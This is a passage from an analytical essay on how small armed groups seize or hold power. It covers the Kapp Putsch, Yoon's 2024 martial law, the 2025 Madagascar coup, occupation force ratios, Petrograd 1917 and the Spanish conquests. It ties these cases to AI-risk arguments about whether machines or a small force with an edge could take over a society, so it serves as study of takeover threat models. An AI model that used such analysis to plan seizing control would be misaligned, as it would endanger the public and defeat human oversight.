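The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to shrink its army after the First World War. In February 1920, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the disbanding of a naval brigade of about 5,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to disband it. Early on 13 March the brigade marched into the capital, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

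During the night, Noske had asked the army's senior officers to defend the government. Almost all refused, including Hans von Seeckt, who reportedly told him that German troops do not fire on each other. Most of the cabinet fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. Kapp now held the government quarter, and no unit nearby was willing to fight him.

The civil servants who ran the ministries mostly declined to take Kapp's orders. The central bank would not release money to him because nobody with the authority to sign for it had done so. The trade unions called a general strike, in which perhaps 12 million people took part, and Berlin lost its trams, newspapers, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up on 17 March, after four days in Berlin, and soon fled to Sweden.

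It is hard to know how much the strike contributed to Kapp's failure. He had marched in on a Saturday, so the strike took full effect only on the Monday, and by then many officials had refused to help him. He was also badly prepared, and several commanders who had been waiting to see what happened turned against him as he weakened. But his 5,000 soldiers could not do the work of the bank officials and power-station workers, and shooting some of those workers would not have restored the electricity.

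Kapp's failure does not mean that the soldiers thought the republic legitimate. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, armed workers who had risen against Kapp kept fighting after he fell. The restored government sent the army against them, and troops who had been unwilling to fire on Ehrhardt's men killed more than a thousand people.

Strikes can also make coups more likely. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied governments fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005 and found that strikes raised the risk of a coup attempt, while demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks did not. They explain that officers saw strikes as a sign that the insurgents were winning over the population, and business owners wanted the strikes stopped. In Argentina, officers and business leaders worked together before the coup of 1976. These strikes hurt an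 existing government before a coup, whereas the German strike deprived a new one of the workers it needed.

### Seoul, December 2024: soldiers who did as little as possible

At 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television after months of conflict with an opposition majority in parliament. Because he already headed the government, this was an attempted executive coup. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight.

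Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling on these events, describes what Yoon wanted the police and soldiers to do. His martial law decree banned the activities of parliament and political parties. He telephoned the national police chief six times. Believing that too few lawmakers had arrived to hold a vote, he told the army's special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". Some soldiers broke windows to get into the main building.

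Lawmakers climbed over the walls, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 who had got in voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The police and soldiers sent to the site outnumbered them by about eleven to one. Yoon agreed to lift martial law before dawn, about six hours after he announced it.

The court found that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". Joh (2025), in *Assessing the Ongoing Constitutional Crisis*, puts more weight on the citizens who blocked the soldiers. The two explanations are compatible, since a crowd obstructs soldiers much more effectively when they do not want to hurt anyone. An officer in the unit that defends Seoul later testified that he had been ordered to pull the lawmakers out, and that he had told troops coming to support him to wait at a bridge.

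The soldiers went where Yoon sent them but then did little of what he wanted. South Korea's constitution gives parliament the power to demand that a president lift martial law, so soldiers who dragged lawmakers out would have been stopping them from using that power, in front of cameras. But legitimacy may not have been the only reason they held back. Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned, and many soldiers may have been confused about their task or afraid of prosecution.

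In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, the judge Eungi Hong explains that Yoon told the court he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public about the opposition. If that were true, we could learn little from his failure about whether a determined president could have closed parliament. The court rejected the claim, partly because he had used troops and police to obstruct the lawmakers.

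The armed forces had been more cooperative when an order looked like an ordinary military operation. An appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for martial law, as The Korea Times reports in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Prosecutors had charged him with trying to provoke a North Korean response that could serve as a pretext. Yoon apparently expected people to accept martial law more readily if the country seemed to be in danger. His bodyguards also stayed loyal longer than most, and he used presidential security forces to resist arrest weeks after parliament had impeached him (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

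Courts have since ruled against him in several cases. The main decisions are:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removed Yoon from office, unanimously |
| 19 February 2026 | Seoul Central District Court | Sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection; he appealed |
| 9 July 2026 | Supreme Court | Upheld seven years for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest |
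| 4 December 2026 | Seoul High Court | Gave him 23 years over the drone flights, down from 30 |

The High Court also sentenced the former defence minister to 23 years in prison and the former head of military counterintelligence to ten. Such sentences should make future officers more reluctant to help a president who tries the same thing, at least if they expect the attempt to fail.

### Antananarivo, October 2025: soldiers who changed sides

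In Madagascar, soldiers took power after the president had lost much of his authority amid street protests. The protests, led mostly by young people, began on 25 September 2025 over water and power cuts. The United Nations said at least 22 people died in the first days, some of them shot by security forces, although the government disputed the figure. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his cabinet and appointed a general as prime minister, but the protests continued and the crowds began to demand Rajoelina's resignation.

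On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, a unit based on the edge of the capital, called on the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, then escorted protesters into a central square that the police had kept closed. News reports usually call CAPSAT an elite unit, though its official work is personnel administration and technical services. Its soldiers exchanged fire with gendarmes, but there was no large battle. The next day, CAPSAT announced that it controlled the armed forces and named a new chief of staff, whom the armed forces minister accepted. Rajoelina left the country.

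Rajoelina, who was abroad, tried to dissolve parliament on 14 October. Parliament ignored him and impeached him with 130 votes, well over the two-thirds it needed. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power, and three days later he took the oath as president before the country's highest court.

The protests probably helped CAPSAT by giving its soldiers a reason to disobey that other soldiers could respect, and by showing every unit that defending Rajoelina might mean shooting more civilians. Crowds that appear after a coup, as in Grenada, may be supporting whoever won, but in Madagascar they had been in the streets for more than two weeks before any unit changed sides.

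Still, the coup was not simply the public's choice. CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, when it helped bring Rajoelina to power. Randrianirina had spent time in prison on charges of inciting a mutiny, so he had his own reasons to want the president gone. Some protesters soon complained that he had chosen a prime minister without consulting them. Rajoelina's loss of legitimacy gave the soldiers an opportunity to take power, but it did not automatically make their rule legitimate.

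### Why rich democracies seldom fall

Germany's republic was 16 months old when Kapp marched into Berlin, and Madagascar is one of the poorest countries in the world. There are far fewer examples from rich, long-established democracies. The best-known income threshold for democratic survival comes from the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, who examined regimes between 1950 and 1990. In that period, no democracy collapsed, by a coup or otherwise, in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that line. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

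If the yearly risk were the same in every rich democracy, 736 years without a collapse would rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 0.4% a year (roughly 3 divided by 736). That is low, but it adds up to 18% over half a century. The evidence is also weaker than 736 separate tests, because conditions in a country such as Sweden change little from one year to the next.

Attempts to seize power also happen in fairly rich democracies. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They failed within days, partly because conscripts who had heard de Gaulle on the radio would not follow them. Attempts in Spain in 1981 and South Korea in 2024 also failed, though Spain was hardly an established democracy, since it had held its first free election in four decades only in 1977.

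*When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016), a much larger statistical study, seems to contradict this pattern. It tested 66 proposed causes of coups with monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Researchers can often make a favoured cause look important by choosing which other factors to control for, so Gassebner and colleagues ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of controls. They counted a factor as robust only if its effect pointed the same way in at least 90% of the distribution of estimates. Slow growth, earlier coups and political unrest met this standard, but income and democracy did not.

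Both findings can be right. The regressions test whether a somewhat richer country, or any democracy, faces fewer coup attempts than a similar country, and they treat a democracy in its first month the same as one that is a century old. They also control for earlier coups, and a long period without any is much of what makes a democracy established. Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a strict test is not evidence that a factor has no effect. Their data also cover attempts rather than successes, and they cite the political scientist Curtis Bell's finding that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether they occur.

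Wealth, legitimacy and military professionalism could each explain why rich democracies survive, and they usually occur together. A few countries that had some but not all of them are therefore especially informative:

- Chile had been a democracy for about four decades, with an army known for its professionalism, when that army overthrew the elected president in 1973. It was not rich by Przeworski and Limongi's standard.
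- Qatar was very rich in 1995, when the crown prince deposed his father while the emir was abroad. It was not a democracy.
- Germany's officers in 1920 were among the most highly trained in the world, and most of them would not defend the government.

Wealth alone did not prevent a coup in Qatar, and neither an old democracy nor a professional army prevented one in Chile. The British political scientist Samuel Finer explained in 1962 that officers who take pride in their profession may see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government in office, and then decide that the nation needs rescuing. Training makes soldiers loyal to elected leaders only if the soldiers also believe that those leaders have the right to command them. If so, much of what people call professionalism is soldiers' belief that the government is legitimate. Gassebner and colleagues found that none of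 the military characteristics they tested robustly predicted coups, but they measured things like size and spending, which are weak evidence of what officers believe.

Wealth probably protects a government both directly and by supporting its legitimacy. People are more likely to think a government useful if they live well under it. A rich economy also depends on millions of specialists whom an unwelcome ruler can't easily replace, so a refusal to cooperate like the one Kapp met would do more damage. But avoiding coups also makes countries more likely to become rich, because coups reduce growth. There have been too few attempts in rich democracies to measure how much each factor contributes. Countries with all three have a very good record, but there is no comparable record for rich democracies that have lost one of them.

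### The price of ruling without consent

Suppose a force does take such a country, and the population refuses to accept it. Military planners have tried to estimate how many soldiers and police it takes to keep order in a hostile country, and they often cite a ratio of 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. The figure goes back to the American analyst James Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. He reasoned that the number should depend on the size of the population rather than the number of rebels, because most of the force has to guard people and places. He then compared several operations:

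| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US police in peacetime, 1993 | 2.3 |
| US police-style occupation of Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | About 20 |

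Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He did not set 20 per 1,000, the top of his range, as a requirement, but it was later treated as one. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that Quinlivan applied the ratio to Iraq in 2003 and concluded that stabilising a country of 25 million people would require 500,000 foreign troops. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps put 20 per 1,000 in their counterinsurgency manual as a minimum.

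The military historian John McGrath argued that the rule rested on questionable assumptions and calculated his own average from seven operations. Jeffrey Friedman compared 171 campaigns in 2011 and found no threshold at which success became likely.

Two other studies drew on the same US Army database but disagreed about the minimum force needed. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), one analysed 42 conflicts and put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, rising with the level of violence. The other, *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* by Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), analysed 41 conflicts and supported a minimum of 20 per 1,000. It counted only people living where the fighting took place, whereas most researchers use the population of the whole country. It also counted a campaign as a success if the rebels did not win militarily,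 even if it ended in a stalemate.

Kneece and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 per 1,000 and 75% at 40. Interpolating between these estimates gives only about a 55% chance at 20 per 1,000. Three forces with more than 50 per 1,000 still lost, so 20 per 1,000 is better treated as a rough indication of scale than as a guarantee of control.

For the United States, with about 340 million people, the ratios imply the following totals:

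| Per 1,000 | Based on | Total for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | US police in peacetime | 782,000 |
| 2.8 | Lowest of the estimated minimums | 952,000 |
| 20 | Malaya, Northern Ireland and the army manual | 6.8 million |
| 40 | 75% chance of success, according to Kneece and colleagues | 13.6 million |

The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty and about 2.1 million including the reserves and National Guard. A force of 6.8 million would be more than five times the active-duty force and more than three times the total. The new rulers would have about 2.9 million people, or 8.5 per 1,000 residents, even if every soldier, reservist and police officer obeyed them.

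The difference between the first and third rows, about 6 million people, is a crude measure of how many more personnel an American government would need to hold the country without consent. It assumes that the whole country resists. If serious resistance were confined to areas with 50 million people, 20 per 1,000 would mean a force of a million there, and ordinary policing might be enough elsewhere. The ratios also come mostly from wars against armed rebels, and a population that only strikes and disobeys might require fewer soldiers. But as Kapp found, adding soldiers might not overcome strikes and disobedience. His 5,000 men amounted to roughly 2.6 per 1,000 Berliners, slightly more than a peacetime police force, and even 20 per 1,000 could not have run the ministries.

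### Why collaborators make occupation cheaper

Foreign rulers have often used far fewer of their own people to hold a country than these numbers suggest. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with an army of about 230,000, fewer than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants. Roughly two-thirds of those soldiers were Indian. In occupied France during the Second World War, a few thousand German police relied on about 100,000 French police.

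Even Quinlivan's highest ratios include local people. In Malaya, the full-time security force of about 111,000 included more than 71,000 regular police and special constables, most of them recruited locally. The regular troops alone amounted to about 7 per 1,000 inhabitants. The British could also call on a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, which the ratio of 20 per 1,000 leaves out.

Suppose an occupier needs 200,000 soldiers and police to hold a country of 10 million. If 150,000 of the existing police and soldiers keep working, the occupier has to supply only 50,000. If two-thirds of the local forces quit, it has to supply 150,000, and more if any of those who quit join the resistance.

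A foreign soldier is also a poor replacement for a local police officer, who speaks the language, knows the district and can often tell who is lying. Local officials already know how to collect taxes, which can pay the police. Each person who keeps working makes resistance look less promising to the others, just as each neutral battalion helps plotters during a coup.

Many collaborators don't consider the new rulers legitimate. Some cooperate to keep their salary or protect their town, and others because they think refusing would achieve nothing. In Hume's terms, they may believe obedience is in their interest without believing the ruler has a right to it. Such cooperation can end quickly when expectations change. In August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a government that officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police lost most of its provincial capitals in under two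 weeks. Many of its forces surrendered or went home without a fight, and the Taliban entered Kabul with far fewer fighters than the government's official total.

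## Petrograd, October 1917: the four factors in one case

In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, took Petrograd, then the capital of Russia, in about a day. Historians disagree about whether this was a coup or a popular revolution, but participants left enough accounts for us to examine size, surprise, acquiescence and legitimacy separately.

For each factor, we can ask whether the Bolsheviks would still have won if it had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. If so, that factor was not necessary in Petrograd, though it might be elsewhere. The answers are judgements, but they can draw on two other events of 1917, a failed rising in Petrograd in July and the battle for Moscow that began as Petrograd fell. Dates follow the calendar Russia then used, which was 13 days behind the modern one.

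### Two days in October

After the tsar abdicated in March, a Provisional Government took over, headed from July by Alexander Kerensky. It shared power in the capital with the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers. In its first days the Soviet told soldiers to obey the government's military orders only if those orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. The old police had disintegrated, so the government depended on those soldiers to keep order. By September the Bolsheviks had a majority in the Soviet, and Leon Trotsky became its chairman.

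In October the government tried to move much of the garrison to the front. The soldiers refused to go, and the Soviet's new Military Revolutionary Committee began giving them orders instead. Early on 24 October, troops loyal to Kerensky raided a Bolshevik printing house, and opposing soldiers retook it within hours. That afternoon the committee gained control of the central telegraph office, largely thanks to the soldiers stationed there, according to the British socialist website Counterfire. From about 2 a.m. on 25 October, its forces occupied government buildings and communications across the city, mostly without a fight. Kerensky drove off that morning to look for loyal troops. His ministers stayed in the Winter Palace until the attackers arrested them at about 2 a.m. the next day.

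Estimates of the forces involved vary:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Active Bolshevik forces, according to Trotsky | 25,000 to 30,000 at most |
| Active Bolshevik forces, higher estimates | 30,000 to 40,000, including 10,000 sailors |
| Garrison in and around Petrograd, February | 215,000 to 300,000 |
| Garrison in and around Petrograd, autumn | About 150,000 |
| Winter Palace defenders, before many left | About 1,500 to 3,000 |

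The first figure comes from Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution*. He helped organise the rising and wrote the book in exile, wanting to show that the rising had expressed the will of the majority. Counterfire also gives "perhaps 25,000 armed men", though this may derive from his estimate. The garrison figures come from the historian Alexander Rabinowitch's *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, which explains that published totals differ enormously because troops kept moving and writers disagree about which units to include. The number of people defending the palace is hard to establish because cadets, Cossacks and others came and went all day. By the end, the women's battalion there had only about 140 members left.

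If Trotsky is right, the seizing force was about a fifth or a sixth the size of the garrison. At the palace, however, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by perhaps ten to one. The operation was far bigger than the ones in Togo or Liberia.

### With fewer Red Guards

The Red Guards, the armed workers who did much of the occupying, could probably have brought down the government with a third of their number. Trotsky writes that the barracks, the fortress and the arms stores were won over from within, so the detachments only had to enter the places where the garrison had no one. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist who witnessed the events and opposed the Bolsheviks, thought they could have taken the palace far more easily in the early hours of 25 October, when only its usual guard of cadets was there. Trotsky agreed, and blamed the delay on inexperienced commanders who insisted on a force so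 much larger than the defenders' that they could not direct it. While they assembled their ring of troops, more defenders entered the building.

The fighting in Moscow gives reason to doubt that numbers explain the result in Petrograd. Nikolai Muralov, one of the Bolshevik leaders in Moscow, claimed that his side outnumbered its opponents ten to one, which under Lanchester's square law is a hundredfold advantage in strength. Yet the fighting lasted eight days, with pauses. Muralov blamed poor leadership and ignorance of street fighting, and Trotsky added that the political leaders in Moscow had been hesitant.

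Malakhovsky, a former Red Guard organiser, objected that the workers supplied the initiative, doing the occupying and the fighting while the garrison remained "semi-passive". Trotsky replied that the workers could simply walk into these buildings only because the garrison "supported or at least did not hinder" them. Both can be right, since somebody had to enter the buildings, but fewer than 25,000 people were needed to do it.

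Kerensky might have fallen even without a rising. A national Congress of Soviets opened on 25 October with about 670 delegates. About 60% of them were either Bolsheviks (300) or Left Socialist Revolutionaries (nearly 100), a party with wide peasant support that also favoured his removal. Swain (2017), in *The Centenary of the Russian Revolution*, argues that a social revolution brought the Bolsheviks to power, and that Lenin aimed his coup at the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, not at the government, so that only the Bolsheviks would benefit. If so, without the Red Guards a coalition of socialist parties would most likely have replaced the Provisional Government.

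The Bolsheviks needed more willing fighters in the following week. On 29 October roughly 800 men, mostly military cadets, rose against them in Petrograd, and Kerensky returned to the outskirts with a small force of Cossacks. A thousand men spread around the city's public buildings might have struggled to defeat both.

### Without surprise

Most of this experiment has already happened, because the rising was hardly a secret. On 10 October the Bolshevik Central Committee voted 10 to 2 for an armed uprising. The two who voted against it, Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, made their objections public, and newspapers discussed the coming attempt. Kerensky knew about it too, but his government did not know the exact day and hour, and its opponents presented each step as a defence of the Soviet against an attack.

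Sukhanov believed that the government could still have acted on the warning and captured the committee's headquarters with "a good detachment of 500 men" on 23 October or the following night. Trotsky conceded that the building was poorly defended, but asked where Kerensky would have found 500 such men. The cadet schools were divided, the Cossacks were unreliable, and picking individuals from many units would have revealed the plan. He also argued that the first shots would have brought tens of thousands of armed people to the building, and that other leaders, including Lenin, were elsewhere.

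Trotsky had reasons to make his victory look inevitable, and a successful raid would surely have caused confusion. But the government's actual attempt to act first supports him. It raided the printing house and lost the building the same morning. A warning is much less useful to a government that can't find reliable troops to send.

The Bolsheviks could have achieved more surprise. In September, Lenin proposed surrounding the theatre where a conference of moderate socialists and their allies was meeting and arresting everyone inside. Trotsky acknowledged that this would have been quick and unexpected, but objected that the party would have been acting alone and might have lost its still unstable majority in the Soviet after a first setback. In effect, the party gave up surprise in exchange for legitimacy, and in this case that seems to have been a good choice.

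### With a garrison willing to fight

If one soldier in five had fought for the government, the defenders would have had 30,000 men, as many as Trotsky's highest estimate for the attackers. The rising would then probably have failed, or at least turned into a long battle like the one in Moscow.

The July rising shows how quickly the garrison could change the outcome. The First Machine Gun Regiment started it after receiving orders to send men and weapons to the front. Other regiments and large numbers of workers joined, and at its height almost no troops in the city would help the government. But several regiments that had been among the first to rebel against the tsar stayed out. Then news arrived that loyal troops were on their way from the front, and evidence was published that supposedly proved Lenin was a German agent. Rabinowitch writes that neutral regiments then sided with the government,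 and the rising collapsed. This fits Singh's account of waiting units, although the accusation against Lenin may have changed what soldiers wanted as well as what they expected.

The comparison with July is flawed because the Bolshevik leaders had not yet decided to take power. They joined the July demonstrations late and reluctantly, and Lenin thought the provinces and the army at the front would oppose them. A committed leadership might have done better with the same soldiers.

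By October, the soldiers had a strong reason not to defend Kerensky, who wanted to send them to the war. Even those who were not Bolsheviks could prefer the side that would let them stay, and many soldiers did nothing on the day of the rising. Trotsky, who had led it, wrote that the garrison "decided the outcome of the struggle". Soviet writers later attacked him for giving the workers too little credit.

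The outcome also depended on the army outside the capital. Taylor argues in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917* that the Bolsheviks would have failed if the armed forces had put up concerted resistance. With one significant exception, the high command at first followed Kerensky's orders to send troops to Petrograd, but it made no serious effort to resist once his government had clearly collapsed. Taylor adds that theories of military coups overlook the gulf between officers and ordinary soldiers, which was the main obstacle to concerted action in Russia. Even a general who wanted to save the government might have had no troops to send.

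Soldiers had similar power in other cities. In Kazan, on the Volga, the rising succeeded before the one in Petrograd had started. The revolutionary writer Victor Serge records a conversation in which a local militant was asked what he would have done if the capital had not risen. He replied that refusing power was impossible because "the garrison wouldn't let us".

### With a more popular government

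With more support, the Provisional Government would probably have survived October, and the Bolsheviks might not have tried to overthrow it. Kerensky's government was unelected, had continued an unpopular war, and had postponed both land reform and a national election. Trotsky thought that the party could have seized Petrograd in July but not held it, and that from mid-September it could do both. He put the favourable period at three or four months, which resembles Capozza's description of plotters who wait for their chances to improve.

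The new rulers also needed legitimacy, and they got much of it from the Soviet. In the weeks before the rising, Bolshevik organisers kept reporting that soldiers would not come out for the party. At a meeting in Moscow, delegates doubted that the troops would respond to the party's committee, but thought that "at the summons of the Soviet they might all come out". In Petrograd, one regiment said it would act only on an order from the Congress of Soviets. These reports are better than most evidence on coups, because the organisers wrote them before they knew how the rising would end and were giving their own leaders unwelcome news.

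Historians agree less about how popular the Bolsheviks themselves were. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch notes that Soviet historians described a popular armed uprising, while Western historians most often described a well-executed military coup that lacked significant popular support. Others in the West blamed an accident of history, or a government that had been too soft on the radical left. The national election in November gives some support to both camps. The Bolsheviks won only 175 of 715 seats nationally, but they came first in Petrograd, the city they had needed to capture, with about 45% of the vote.

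Removing one factor at a time also has limits in this case. The garrison refused to fight for the government largely because the government was unpopular, so changing one of these factors would probably have changed the other. The results also wouldn't apply to a country with a loyal army, where a force of 25,000 might have been too small and two weeks of open preparation might have been fatal. Surprise and numbers mattered little in Petrograd because so few people were willing to fight for the government.

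### Malaparte's thousand men

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte drew almost the opposite lesson in *Technique du coup d'état* (1931). He credited the victory to Trotsky's tactics rather than Lenin's politics. In his account, the government guarded its ministries while about a thousand trained men, led by technicians, captured the services on which the capital and those ministries depended, such as electricity, railways and telephones. Malaparte thought the method would work against any modern state, whatever the political conditions. He wrote that the Bolsheviks would have done just as well against Raymond Poincaré, the tough French statesman, as they did against Kerensky.

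In his Copenhagen speech *In Defence Of October*, Trotsky (1932) rejected this praise and complained that Malaparte had invented the conversations in which Trotsky and Lenin argued about strategy. In one, Malaparte has Trotsky say, "The insurrection needs nothing, it is self-sufficing." Trotsky called this absurd and asked why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough.

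The question is a good one, but it does not fully answer Malaparte, who could have said that hardly anyone had learned the technique yet. Trotsky's history contains a stronger objection. Until the last day, the government still had the telephones, the telegraph and the State Bank working for it, but it was helpless because it had no soldiers to protect them. Holding the technical services therefore did not keep Kerensky in power. Trotsky still thought these services mattered. He compared the committee before the rising to a clock with a working mechanism but no hands or face, because it could not govern without the telegraph and the bank.

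The Bolsheviks held the buildings before they controlled the services. Many civil servants went on strike, and the State Bank refused for weeks to release money to the new government. Kapp met the same kind of refusal in Berlin in 1920 and lasted four days. The Bolsheviks outlasted the resistance, partly because they had many more supporters among workers and soldiers than Kapp did.

Later historians have given Malaparte little support on his main point. Those who see October as a coup by a small group agree with him that it didn't need a mass uprising. But for Taylor the result depended on the army's failure to resist, for Rabinowitch on the struggle for the garrison, and for Swain on a social revolution already under way, all of which are political conditions. Malaparte's figure of a thousand men is also hard to reconcile with Trotsky's 25,000, unless Malaparte counted only the specialists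 and left out everyone who made their work possible.

The book is still interesting as an early version of the argument that technology lets a few people seize a modern state. An industrial society depends on a small number of complicated systems, so a small group of technicians could capture those systems and force everyone who relies on them to submit. Newer versions of the argument replace the technicians with machines. In Petrograd, the claims about dependence and capture were roughly true, but capturing the systems did not force everyone to submit, because holding a telephone exchange does not give a group control over its operators or over a regiment that decides to take it back.

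### From a city to a country

In many cities the local soviet and garrison took over within days or weeks, so the Bolsheviks did not have to conquer all of Russia from Petrograd. But they were a minority in the newly elected assembly, which they closed in January 1918 after it had met for one day. By the middle of that year they were fighting a full civil war against several armies led by former tsarist officers.

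The Red Army grew to about five million people by late 1920, at least 160 times as many as Trotsky counted in the streets of Petrograd. Only a fraction of the five million were front-line troops. Many of the army's officers had served the tsar, and Taylor considers the government's ability to mobilise them crucial to its victory. About 800,000 combatants died, and seven to ten million people died from all causes.

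The army's five million soldiers don't show how many were needed to rule Russia without consent, because the army was also fighting organised opponents and foreign troops across a huge territory. Some of the soldiers believed in the revolution, while many others were drafted peasants who deserted when they could. To raise such an army, the Bolsheviks needed officials to register recruits, railway workers to move them and peasants' grain to feed them. They took much of that grain by force.

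## Whether better weapons can replace numbers

Coup-makers usually carry the same weapons as the soldiers who might stop them, so coups provide little evidence of what better weapons can do. The most famous cases of small forces with superior weapons are two sixteenth-century Spanish expeditions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire, in the Andes, with 168 men in 1532 and captured its emperor that November. Some people who study AI risk cite both conquests as evidence that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a society thousands of times larger.

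### Cortés before and after he had allies

In August 1519 Cortés marched inland toward the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with 300 Spaniards, 17 horses, 200 porters and 50 warriors from the Totonacs, a coastal people. On the way he met the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had resisted the Aztecs for nearly sixty years. The battles that followed are the best evidence of what Spanish weapons could do alone, because Cortés had almost no allies yet and smallpox had not arrived.

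According to HistoryNet, about 3,000 Tlaxcalans attacked in the first ambush, and larger forces came later. The Spaniards had 32 crossbows, 15 harquebuses (early muskets) and four light cannons. These weapons kept the Tlaxcalans at a distance, and armour kept Spanish deaths low. After heavy losses in several daytime attacks, the Tlaxcalans attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not see far enough to use the longer range of their weapons. Spanish horsemen broke up the attack. By then 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. HistoryNet estimates that the porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of heavy fighting.

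Tlaxcala saved Cortés by calling off the war. One of its four rulers withdrew his troops, partly to weaken a rival, but the confederacy also had a strategic reason to stop, because the Aztecs had surrounded it and were winning over its allies. Armies in the region won battles by breaking the enemy's line, which was difficult when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns and crossbows had just broken the Tlaxcalans' line. In HistoryNet's account, Tlaxcala decided to use the Spaniards as shock troops to open gaps for thousands of its own warriors. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 Tlaxcalan warriors joined Cortés at this stage.

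Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for several months. He also defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added most of its men to his own. But the Aztecs rose up after Spaniards massacred people at a religious festival. Cortés lost two-thirds of his men when he fled the city on 30 June 1520, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*.

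| Episode | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, September 1519 | 300 | About 50 | 3,000, later more | Stalemate, then alliance |
| Flight from Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Several thousand | 20,000 or more | Heavy Spanish defeat |
| Otumba, July 1520 | About 600 | About 800 | 10,000 to 20,000 | Spaniards and Tlaxcalans won |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 | City fell after 11 weeks |

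All these numbers are rough. The conquistadors wanted rewards from the Spanish crown, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the size of the armies they faced and to play down the help they received.

Even so, the Spaniards at the siege were only about 0.5% to 2% of their own side. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting alone against 100,000 warriors would each have had to be 10,000 times as effective as an opponent to match them. With 100,000 allies, the two sides were about equal before counting any advantage from Spanish weapons.

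### Cajamarca

When Pizarro arrived in Peru, Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a war for the Inca throne. Atahualpa knew where the Spaniards were and could have ambushed them in the mountains, according to EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru*, but he let them reach Cajamarca, the town where he was camped. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* puts the Inca army there at 80,000. Pizarro had 106 foot soldiers, 62 horsemen, four cannons and 12 harquebuses.

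On 16 November 1532, Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro in the town square and left his army outside. The archived encyclopedia article *Battle of Cajamarca* estimates that he brought 3,000 to 8,000 people, who were unarmed attendants or lightly armed guards. The Spaniards, who had hidden around the square, opened fire and charged on horseback. They killed about 2,000 people and seized Atahualpa, and lost at most five of their own.

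Atahualpa's army outnumbered the Spaniards by nearly 500 to 1, but hardly any of it was in the square. The people in the square outnumbered the Spaniards by between 18 and 48 to 1, and few of them could fight back. Horses and steel made the attack faster and more terrifying. Deception contributed at least as much, because it brought Atahualpa to the Spaniards without his soldiers. If he had arrived with 5,000 armed men who expected an attack, the Spaniards would have faced a fight more like the battles with Tlaxcala, in a confined space and with no way to retreat.

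The army outside did not attack, perhaps for fear of getting Atahualpa killed. He kept giving orders from captivity for about eight months, until Pizarro had him executed. By then, about 150 more Spaniards had arrived. Pizarro also gained support from Huáscar's followers and from peoples the Incas had recently conquered, and he installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor.

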